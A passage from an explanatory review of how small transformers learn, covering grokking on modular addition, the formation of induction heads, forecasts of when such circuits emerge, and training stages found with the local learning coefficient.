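On an unseen pair, the circuit raises the right answer's logit, while the memorized solution effectively adds noise because it contains no information about that pair. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of m over each of the other 112 answers, and the memorized solution adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit. The model is correct when the right answer still has the highest logit, which happens about 8% of the time when m = 1, 31% when m = 2, 66% when m = 3 and 91% when m = 4. So as the lead grows steadily, accuracy stays low at first, then climbs steeply and levels off.

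Halving the noise while the lead stays at 2 has the same effect as doubling the lead, and raises accuracy from 31% to 91% with no change in the circuit. The cleanup phase does roughly this. The evidence from real runs is consistent with this explanation, because a partly trained model gets many more unseen pairs right once a researcher removes everything but the key frequencies. During circuit formation, the model already has most of what it needs to generalize, but the remains of memorization interfere with it.

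Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without using knowledge of the algorithm. They split each network into its final matrix and everything before it, and measured how easily the internal vectors for different answers could be separated. On modular addition and two other tasks, separability improved gradually before test accuracy jumped, while the final matrix remained tuned to the training examples. They also found that a well-known example of grokking, on images of handwritten digits, was a false case. Its apparent delay arose because an unusual training set-up had damaged the internal vectors early on.

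### How the choice of plot changes the picture

Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right answer first. Suppose the right answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.45 while one wrong answer stays at 0.50. The loss on that question falls from 4.6 to 0.8, but accuracy remains zero. A small further shift in probability toward the right answer then makes the model's answer correct. If many questions reach that point at about the same time, the accuracy curve jumps even though the probabilities of the right answers were rising all along.

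The scale of the vertical axis also affects how sudden a drop in loss looks. If a loss starts at 16 and halves every 300 epochs, 94% of the drop happens in the first 1,200 epochs, and on a linear axis the curve then seems to lie flat at zero. On a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same height, the curve is a straight line and no moment stands out. The logarithmic axis also shows improvements that the linear one hides, such as a fall from 0.01 to 0.0000002.

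A logarithmic time axis can make late changes look more sudden. On a linear axis from 0 to 40,000 epochs, memorization takes up 3.5% of the width and the cleanup phase takes up 11.5%. On a logarithmic axis starting at epoch 1, memorization takes up more than two thirds of the width and cleanup takes up less than 4%.

Test loss also stays high and then drops during grokking, so the jump isn't just an artifact of plotting accuracy. Even restricted loss, which starts to fall long before, falls faster once grokking begins. Nanda and colleagues speculate that as the circuit improves, the model needs its memorized answers less, so weight decay removes them faster.

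In another of the team's experiments, a model trained to add five-digit numbers learned the digits of the answer in separate sudden steps. Most of these steps appeared as small bumps in the average loss, but one was invisible because it overlapped with another, which illustrates Nanda's point that an average loss can hide sudden changes. This model saw fresh examples throughout training, so its training and test loss fell together and it didn't grok, but a model trained on only 700 examples did. So a sudden improvement doesn't require a gap between training and test performance, and the gap appears when data is scarce.

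### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether small changes to the model would lead to a different algorithm from the angle-adding one, which they named the Clock. They trained two kinds of model on addition modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. The other gave both numbers the same fixed attention, so it could average their embeddings but couldn't use attention to multiply them.

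The second model still reached 100%, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that it used another algorithm, the Pizza. It also places a and b on a circle but then takes the point halfway between them. Writing w for 2πk/p, this midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the center whose direction depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, like toppings along one cut through a pizza. The MLP layer then finds the line using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy for it to compute. The resulting score is

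score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. In the example with p = 7 and k = 1, that factor is 0.62 for 3 + 5, so the right answer scores 0.62 instead of 1. For 4 + 4 the factor is 1, and for 2 + 6 it is only 0.22, although all three sums equal 1. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is near the center and the answer is hard to read. Other frequencies make up for this, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. With only its main circle, the Pizza model got 32.8% of answers right, and with three circles 91.4%. The Clock model got 100% with three.

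Zhong and colleagues used two tests to tell the Pizza and Clock algorithms apart. The first compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses are alike in the Pizza, which had a similarity score of 99%, compared with 33% for the Clock. The second test, distance irrelevance, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the right answer's logit depends strongly on a − b. The Pizza model scored 0.17 and the Clock model 0.85.

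Zhong and colleagues then blended the two designs, mixing a fraction α of normal attention with fixed attention. Models with high α mostly learned the Clock and those with low α mostly learned the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary lay at a higher α in wider models. They attribute this to width strengthening the MLP layer more than attention. The comparison includes only models whose embeddings formed clean circles, about a third of the one-layer models that solved the task and roughly a tenth of the deeper ones. Others had embeddings along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not fully explain.

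### One algorithm or several?

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, argue that these differences are less fundamental than they seem. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the learned solutions to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any whole number from 0 to 14. If the remainders are 1 and 2, for example, the number must be 7. Each remainder leaves a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only one number is in both sets.

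A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron that follows a wave can do something similar to dividing by a factor. The neuron is active on a set of numbers that lie close together on that wave's circle. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Neurons at several frequencies pick out different sets that contain the right answer, and adding their outputs makes that answer stand out. The team trained transformers and plain MLP networks of one to four layers and found that this description fitted them all.

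They also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, even odds (ρ = 0.5) and a margin of a tenth (δ = 0.1), this gives m > 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues found three to five in their one-layer models with this modulus and 30% of the data.

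In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took all the first-layer neurons at one frequency and treated their input values for each pair (a, b) as the coordinates of a point. If each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, and the two waves have the same offset, the points form a flat disc. The Pizza algorithm should produce this disc, while the Clock algorithm should produce a circle. When the team analyzed the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published, both formed discs, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two attention designs were almost indistinguishable by where their neurons were most active. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

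The dispute depends on what "the same algorithm" means. Zhong and colleagues call two algorithms different if their outputs depend on the inputs in different ways. McCracken and colleagues say two networks run the same algorithm if both fit one template, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues check whether two networks have the same shape at the same stage of the computation, or whether one network's shape is a flattened version of the other's.

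These claims are mostly compatible. The two published models have first layers of the same shape, but one model's scores depend much more on a − b, and the shared shape doesn't by itself explain that difference. The 2025 results weaken the claim that standard attention adds the angles cleanly before the MLP layer. It is less certain how far this applies to the original model, because Nanda and colleagues measured products inside two of its heads. They also trained it on 30% of the pairs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their own networks on 90% with much weaker weight decay. A broad template separates waves from a memorized table, but it can't explain why one network's errors depend on a − b and another's don't.

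The choice of description also affects the progress measures. Restricted loss is computed using only the waves in a + b. In a Pizza model, this would replace the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| with its average, about 0.64, for every pair. Pairs that the Pizza algorithm handles badly would then look as easy as the rest, making the circuit seem better than it is.

### Multiplication, longer inputs and deeper models

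Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that models spread their embeddings over every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that those studies had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so every nonzero number is a power of 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

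Nguyen trained the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113, using the same settings but excluding zero. The model memorized the training data by about epoch 500 and grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. With the numbers in their usual order, no neuron had more than 85% of its activity at one frequency. With the numbers sorted by exponent, 496 of the 512 neurons did, and the embedding had four key frequencies. Sorting also raised the embedding's concentration score from 0.07 to 0.58, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly across frequencies) to 1 (concentrated at one). The pattern held for ten primes and in about 80% of seeds. Nguyen's evidence is limited to these patterns and doesn't include the ablations that confirmed the algorithm for addition. Even so, it shows that a researcher who assumed the usual order would have seen no circuit to track.

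In sparse modular addition, only some of the numbers in a sequence count towards the sum, so the model also has to learn which ones matter. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics* (ICML 2026) found that the model learned in two stages and formed attention circuits called clustering heads. The loss sometimes spiked during training, which the paper attributes to normalization layers. These layers rescale the model's internal vectors, and the loss can curve so sharply near them that an ordinary training step overshoots. The models of Nanda and colleagues had no normalization layers, so their runs couldn't have spiked for this reason.

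*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) uses 960 training runs to test a set-up designed to speed up grokking. The set-up keeps the residual stream at a fixed length, normalizes and rescales the final scores, starts the embeddings as waves and uses no weight decay. Results with deeper models were mixed, but with one layer, the set-up passed 95% test accuracy in all 25 runs of one experiment, after 768 epochs on average. The ordinary set-up did so in only 8 of 25 runs within 50,000 epochs. Models with random embeddings instead of waves still grokked quickly, after 1,240 epochs on average. Fast grokking didn't need weight decay either, as long as both the stream and the final matrix had fixed lengths. But with a fixed-length stream and neither weight decay nor a normalized final matrix, no run succeeded. Some limit on the size of the weights or scores therefore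 seems to matter, and weight decay is only one way to impose it.

The ordinary set-up was surprisingly slow, given how closely it matched the one Nanda and colleagues used. Its learning rate was 0.0006 instead of 0.001, but by Truong and colleagues' formula that should lengthen the delay by only about two thirds. Some other difference, perhaps in the starting weights, probably contributed.

In a separate test of depth, the fast set-up succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with one layer and 9 of 10 with two, but in none with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers. The ordinary set-up still succeeded in some runs at these depths. In another experiment, all 50 two-layer runs passed 95% accuracy, but 29 later fell to 95% or below at least once, and 7 finished there. Stopping each run at its first success would have hidden these drops. The team tested accuracy only every 200 epochs, so they may have missed other brief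 drops.

Hampton and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't look for circuits. The deep models that failed may never have formed the trigonometric circuit, or they may have formed it and kept too much of what they had memorized. Computing excluded loss at every frequency on their saved checkpoints could help distinguish these two possibilities.

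## Induction heads: how a two-layer circuit forms

Modular addition is an artificial task, but induction heads also form in models trained on ordinary text. These heads continue patterns that occurred earlier in the prompt. Elhage and colleagues had studied them only in finished models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) then followed them through training and found that they form within a short window that is visible even in the average loss.

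### The circuit on a short sequence

Suppose a model has read A B C D A and must predict the next token. If the pattern repeats, the answer is B. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Copied from the position before | – | A | B | C | D |

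In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the copied tokens in the bottom row. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there. Its value and output matrices then copy the token at that position, B, which raises the logit of B.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads with a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and attending to a token raises that token's logit. Its prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

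A standard one-layer model can't find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. After A B C D A, the correct prediction is B, and after C B A D A, it is D. In a single layer, the attention score depends on the current token and the attended token, but not on the attended token's neighbor. The same four tokens come before the final A in both sequences, so each token gets the same weight in both, and the model makes the same prediction. Positional information could distinguish these two sequences, but it doesn't help when a repeat can come at any distance.

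Different circuits can produce the same behavior. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an early head finds the previous A and copies its position, and a later head shifts that position forward by one. The simple description is also incomplete. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing the attention patterns in two-layer models with idealized ones. A perfect previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. An idealized induction pattern recovered only about 65%, or 75% when it could also match two tokens in a row.

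### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 models, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. The team saved 200 checkpoints of each over about 10 billion tokens. Six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each.

The team measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. After the transition it was lower by about 0.4, and the gap stayed about that size. Since the loss is −ln p, the typical probability of the right token was now about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, up from at most 1.16 times.

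Most of this improvement came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens in the small models, and between about 2.5 and 5 billion in the larger ones. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The loss curve had a small bump there, where the loss fell faster for a while instead of continuing to level off. The one-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning. In the small models, the learning rate warmed up until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window, but the one-layer models had the same schedule, so warm-up alone can't explain the bump.

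Individual predictions changed in the way an induction head would predict. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing repeated mentions of "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The in-context learning score is a good sign that the transition has happened, but it doesn't measure a model's capability well. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score removes that early advantage by subtracting the loss at position 50.

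### Moving the transition and removing the heads

Two things that happen together may have a common cause. Perhaps this is when models first learn to use one layer's output in another, which would make many other circuits possible as well. To test the link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key before it:

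new key at j = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. When s is near 0, the key at B's position is nearly A's key, so the head can match A without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In both cases, in-context learning improved when the induction heads formed.

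Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a head in a finished model can't provide this kind of evidence. Ablation shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the ability developed because the head formed. The smeared key is also an imperfect test, because it gives every head information about the previous token, which could help other circuits that match pairs of tokens.

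The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Ablation is easy to interpret in these models because the logits are close to a sum of the heads' contributions, and the direct path from embedding to unembedding can't use the context, so the heads must do all the in-context learning. In models with MLP layers, removing a head also changes the input to those layers and may break a computation in which the head wasn't really involved. The team didn't run ablations on the larger models because of the computation required.

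Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence accordingly:

| Models | Induction heads do some in-context learning | They do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

They also gave examples of heads in large models that copy random sequences and do more abstract matching. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. These examples make it plausible that such heads play a broad role in in-context learning, but they don't measure how large that role is. "In-context learning" here also means only that later tokens are easier to predict. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) note in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language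 Model Pretraining* that a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt attributed learning a task from a few examples in the prompt mainly to a different set of heads.

Experiments on larger models now provide some causal evidence. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. They took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could continue a repeated sequence and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, keeping the older weights. Doing this for 16 heads, including some that attend to the previous token and some that attend to the token to be copied, recovered most of the missing ability. The older checkpoint could therefore already use the right attention patterns but couldn't yet produce them. However, the team chose the 16 heads by their effect on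 the same prompt, and a repeated sequence is the easiest case for an induction head, so the result doesn't extend to in-context learning in general.

### Freezing parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a method they call clamping to study why the circuit forms so suddenly, which ablations and checkpoints don't explain. From the first training step, they supplied parts of the computation and let the model learn the rest (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*).

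The models had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Each training example contained two handwritten characters with labels, then another character from one of the two classes, and the model had to give its label. The labels were assigned at random in every example, so the model couldn't solve the task by memorizing which label went with which character instead of forming an induction circuit. Accuracy first leveled off at about 50%, when the model had learned to pick one of the two labels in the prompt but not how to tell which was right. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99%.

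Singh and colleagues suspected that several parts were waiting for one another, and illustrated the idea with a product of three vectors. A version with single numbers is enough to see it. Let the loss be ½(1 − abc)², so the model has to make abc equal 1. Gradient descent raises a at a rate proportional to

(1 − abc) · bc

If all three numbers start at 0.01, this rate is about 0.0001 and the loss barely changes for a long time. As the numbers grow, they speed one another up, and the loss suddenly drops. Fixing c at 1 raises the initial rate to 0.01. Fixing both b and c at 1 raises it to 0.99, so a improves without a plateau.

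The transformer behaved similarly:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
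| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |

The sudden drop therefore seems to come from three subcircuits that each form smoothly when the other two are in place. One carries the previous token forward, one matches the current token to it, and one copies the label to the output. The head needs all three to work, but the experiments don't establish a fixed order in which they form. Increasing the number of possible labels delayed the transition by slowing copying, which researchers had assumed was easy while concentrating mostly on the other two subcircuits. Increasing the number of character classes also delayed the transition, by slowing matching.

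All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. The strongest reached 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, and those seven reached about 98% without it. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, so a researcher who only removed heads one at a time might conclude that most of them do nothing.

To find out why the model has so many induction heads, Singh and colleagues retrained it eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer. Every head learned the task on its own, but later than the full set did, so the extra heads help the model learn faster even though the finished model doesn't need them. The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads that each passed their output to several induction heads.

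### From thousands of weights to three numbers

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out mathematically how an induction head forms in a very simple model. The prompt is N item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the model has to output that item's label. Items, labels and positions are random vectors of length D.

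The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. It has no MLP layers or value matrices, and a single matrix replaces each head's query and key matrices. Each layer concatenates its output with the existing vector instead of adding to it, so information from different layers never mixes. The model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 if D is 64.

Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes these weights along only 19 directions, whatever the value of D. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating or reflecting all the items leaves the data's distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must also stay the same. Only multiples of the identity matrix are unchanged by every rotation and reflection, so each block of weights reduces to a single number, or to two where the model also has to link an item's position to its label's. That makes 3 numbers for the first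 layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output.

In experiments, only 3 of the 19 grew large, and they make up an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches.
- γ outputs the label that the second layer has retrieved.

When the team allowed only these three to change, the head formed just as before, even slightly sooner.

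The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data. It shows that a run that starts within the 19 dimensions stays there, but not that a run starting elsewhere moves toward them. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to deeper models and more tasks, with a different number of dimensions for each architecture. Here too, only experiments show that ordinary runs approach the predicted subspace.

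### How context length affects formation time

Because only α, β and γ could change, Muşat and colleagues could also prove how long formation takes, counting each number as formed when it reaches one half. γ forms first, in a time proportional to N. Before training, attention is spread evenly over the prompt, so the second layer returns an average in which the right label has a share of about 1/N. Passing this average to the output already helps slightly. The model in Singh and colleagues' experiments was probably at a similar stage when choosing between the two labels in the prompt.

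β forms next. Its gradient is proportional to 1/N², because the first layer's signal about which item precedes which label is also diluted by a factor of about N. So β takes a time proportional to N². By then the other two parts are in place and α forms quickly.

The total time therefore grows with N². Doubling the number of pairs from 100 to 200 means formation takes about four times as many training steps. If the number of prompts per step stays the same, each step also contains twice as many tokens, so the model needs about eight times as many tokens in total. The factor of four is a good approximation only for long contexts. If the time were 0.5N² + 20N, for instance, going from 10 pairs to 20 would multiply it by 2.4, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 would multiply it by 3.9.

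This part of the proof also assumes that all items, labels and positions are exactly perpendicular to one another, and that the final item always comes from the last pair, although the model cannot exploit that.

Ordinary text gives the opposite result. Aoyama and colleagues trained language models on web text with different batch sizes B (in sequences) and context lengths C (in tokens), added six Pythia models, and fitted a formula for the number of steps until induction heads start to form:

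steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the context length cuts the number of steps by about 35%, although the total number of tokens rises by about 30%. Model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, as in Muşat and colleagues' task, but also provides more tokens per step and, in ordinary text, more repeated pairs to learn from. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, the extra tokens and repeated pairs outweighed the harder search. The quadratic law therefore describes how hard the search is when nothing else changes, and it would be a mistake to use it to plan a language model's training.

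### Can a score warn of the transition?

Researchers could compute the progress measures for modular addition only after training ended, because the network learns different frequencies in each run. But an induction head needs a previous-token head in every run, so researchers can look for that previous-token head from the first checkpoint.

Checkpoints of public models suggest that previous-token heads form before induction heads. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured five sets of Pythia checkpoints. At 1.07 billion tokens, the best previous-token head already gave 37% of its attention to the previous token, while the best induction score was only 0.019. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the best induction score was 0.93. The previous-token head also came first in two generations of OLMo, a family of open language models.

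This seems to contradict Muşat and colleagues' order, in which attention to the previous token forms last. But Howe counts a previous-token head as formed when its score reaches 0.10, a much lower threshold than one half. Attending to the previous token is also often useful by itself in text, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' task it helps only as part of the induction head.

Public checkpoints are too far apart to test a forecast precisely, so Howe trained 30 two-layer models on a synthetic language, changing only the seed. The models learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. They reached a previous-token score of 0.10 a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which they reached it almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned to copy. The best possible threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so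 in practice it detected the transition as it began.

A forecast of 975 steps after the alarm, give or take 150, was right for all 15 runs held back for testing. By comparison, always guessing the middle of the range would be wrong by up to 875 steps. Howe then applied the same rule unchanged to two new set-ups, where it was right in all 10 runs of the first and 9 of 10 runs of the second.

Howe also tested the rule for false alarms. It gave none on models that couldn't learn induction, either because their data had no repetition or because they had only one layer. He then designed a language in which the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction, and the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs that couldn't learn induction. Requiring early signs of copying as well as a previous-token head removed the false alarms, and the combined rule still gave a median of 1,900 steps'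 notice.

Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the 975-step gap between the alarm and the transition. But across 80 runs, the alarm tended to come about 84% of the way to the transition, so an alarm at step 5,000 suggests a transition near step 5,900.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports similar early progress in small transformers on synthetic tasks, where attention moved toward the right pattern while the loss was still flat. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) uses one attention score at step 512 to forecast when induction will appear, and treats the forecast's success as evidence against Baherwani and colleagues' view that abilities emerge at random times. The forecast is compatible with their finding, because the time of emergence can depend on the seed and be unpredictable before training, but become predictable once the first half of the circuit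 has begun to form.

All these forecasts depend on already knowing the circuit, so developers can't use them to anticipate an ability whose parts nobody has identified. They also predict only when an ability will arise, not whether it will last. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the induction score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36, so a developer who stopped measuring after the transition would have missed the loss of much of the circuit.

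## Stages of learning in small models trained on ordinary text

The scores for modular addition and induction heads track circuits that researchers had already found, but a model trained on ordinary text also learns many things that nobody has a score for. To find out when it learns them, researchers need a measurement that responds to any change in the model's internal structure. They can then look for the cause at the checkpoints where the measurement changes direction.

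One such measurement is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

### Room to move the weights

The LLC measures, roughly, how much room there is to move a trained model's weights before the loss rises. Some changes to the weights raise the loss, while others make no difference, perhaps because the model doesn't use those weights or because changes to two weights cancel out. More room means a lower LLC and a simpler model, because the model can perform equally well with less exact weights.

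Strictly, the LLC measures how fast this room shrinks as the researcher allows a smaller rise in loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the checkpoint whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's own. For small ε, this volume is usually proportional to a power of ε:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. For example, if a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² and the model ignores w₂, the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, then λ = ¼, and halving ε leaves 84% of the area.

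The steepness of the loss doesn't affect the LLC. With a loss of 100w₁² + w₂², the disc becomes an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but halving ε still halves that area. When the loss is an ordinary bowl in d weights, the LLC, λ, is d/2. Neural networks have values lower than d/2 because many of their weights are partly or wholly redundant.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander at random near the checkpoint and record how far the loss rises on average:

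estimated λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

Each step of the walk changes the weights w as follows:

w ← w − (h/2) · [nβ · ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise

Here h is the step size, ∇ℓ(w) is the gradient of the loss on a small batch, and w* is the checkpoint's weights. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the term with γ pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise moves them randomly. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The number nβ sets how strongly the loss holds the weights in place. In a bowl with d directions and only a weak pull towards the checkpoint, the loss during the walk averages d/(2nβ) above the minimum. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct value, d/2.

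The estimate can go wrong in several ways. The theory assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, but the loss is still falling in the middle of training. If γ is too small, the walk can escape to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which makes the estimate too low. A larger γ keeps the estimate stable but limits how far the walk explores, and *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the coefficient depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If h is too small, the walk ends before the estimate settles, and if h is too large, the estimate can diverge.

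Lau and colleagues showed that the method is accurate for simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the true value. Nobody knows the true value for a transformer, so in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trust the order of their estimates but not the exact values.

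### From the coefficient to stages

The reason for dividing training into stages comes from the idealized Bayesian learner of singular learning theory. With n training examples, this learner favors the region of weight space where the following quantity, the free energy, is lowest:

nℓ + λ ln n

where ℓ is the region's lowest loss. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. The second region wins once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. The learner then moves from the simpler region to the more accurate one, and its LLC jumps from 10 to 20. Between such moves, the LLC stays level.

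Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) borrowed this idea in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever it was roughly level against the logarithm of training time. The boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and how level the curve has to be. Gradient descent also isn't Bayesian learning, so the team still had to check whether anything happened at the boundaries.

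### Five stages in a two-layer model

Their main model had two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 3.4 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on roughly 5 billion tokens of varied text. Training took about 6 GPU-hours, while estimating the LLC took about 200. The LLC curve divided the run into five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
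| 1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Longer phrases and the use of position |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First part of the induction circuit |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Rest of the induction circuit |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None; the model converges |

None of the four boundaries is obvious in the loss curve. Each doubling of training time lowered the loss by an average of 0.43 in the second stage, 0.47 in the third and 0.40 in the fourth, so on a logarithmic time axis the loss falls at a nearly constant rate across these stages, apart from a small bump as the induction circuit forms. Over the same three stages, the LLC rises, falls and rises again.

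To identify the first stage, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each bigram, or pair of consecutive tokens, appeared in the training text, and compared the model's predictions with these frequencies. The match was closest around step 900, when the model's loss on this comparison was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. After that, the predictions moved away from the bigram frequencies as the model began to use more of the context. The model's vocabulary had only 5,000 tokens, so each bigram was more common than with a vocabulary of normal size. The team thinks this may have made the first stage more distinct.

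The model also began to use position at step 900. Until then, setting its position embeddings to zero barely changed the loss, but afterwards it made predictions worse. The model also got much better at predicting common sequences of three or four tokens, such as "L/in/ux", and improved faster on these than on ordinary text of the same length.

In the third stage, two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token. In the fourth, two second-layer heads became induction heads and in-context learning improved sharply. At about 102,000 tokens per step, the fourth stage ran from 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, which overlaps the window Olsson and colleagues found. Here the learning rate was constant, so warm-up can't have caused the transition.

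The fifth stage lasted two thirds of training and lowered the loss almost as much as the fourth, but the team's metrics showed no major change. The method can therefore miss a lot of learning, or at least leave it unexplained. The fall in the LLC during the third stage is also unexplained.

This single run passed through much the same sequence that Elhage and colleagues had seen across separate finished models with zero, one and two layers. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model. At step 900, like the two-layer model, it matched the bigram frequencies best, began to use position and improved on common phrases. However, its LLC had peaked at step 400 and then fallen, so the same change in behavior can come with a different LLC curve.

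All five seeds of the two-layer model went through the first four stages, and in three seeds the last stage split further. Wang and colleagues used slightly different estimation settings and found no third stage in some of their four seeds. When they measured the LLC on other kinds of text, the dip sometimes appeared up to 1,000 steps earlier, and they attributed this mainly to the settings. The third stage is therefore the least certain of the first four.

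### Small regression transformers

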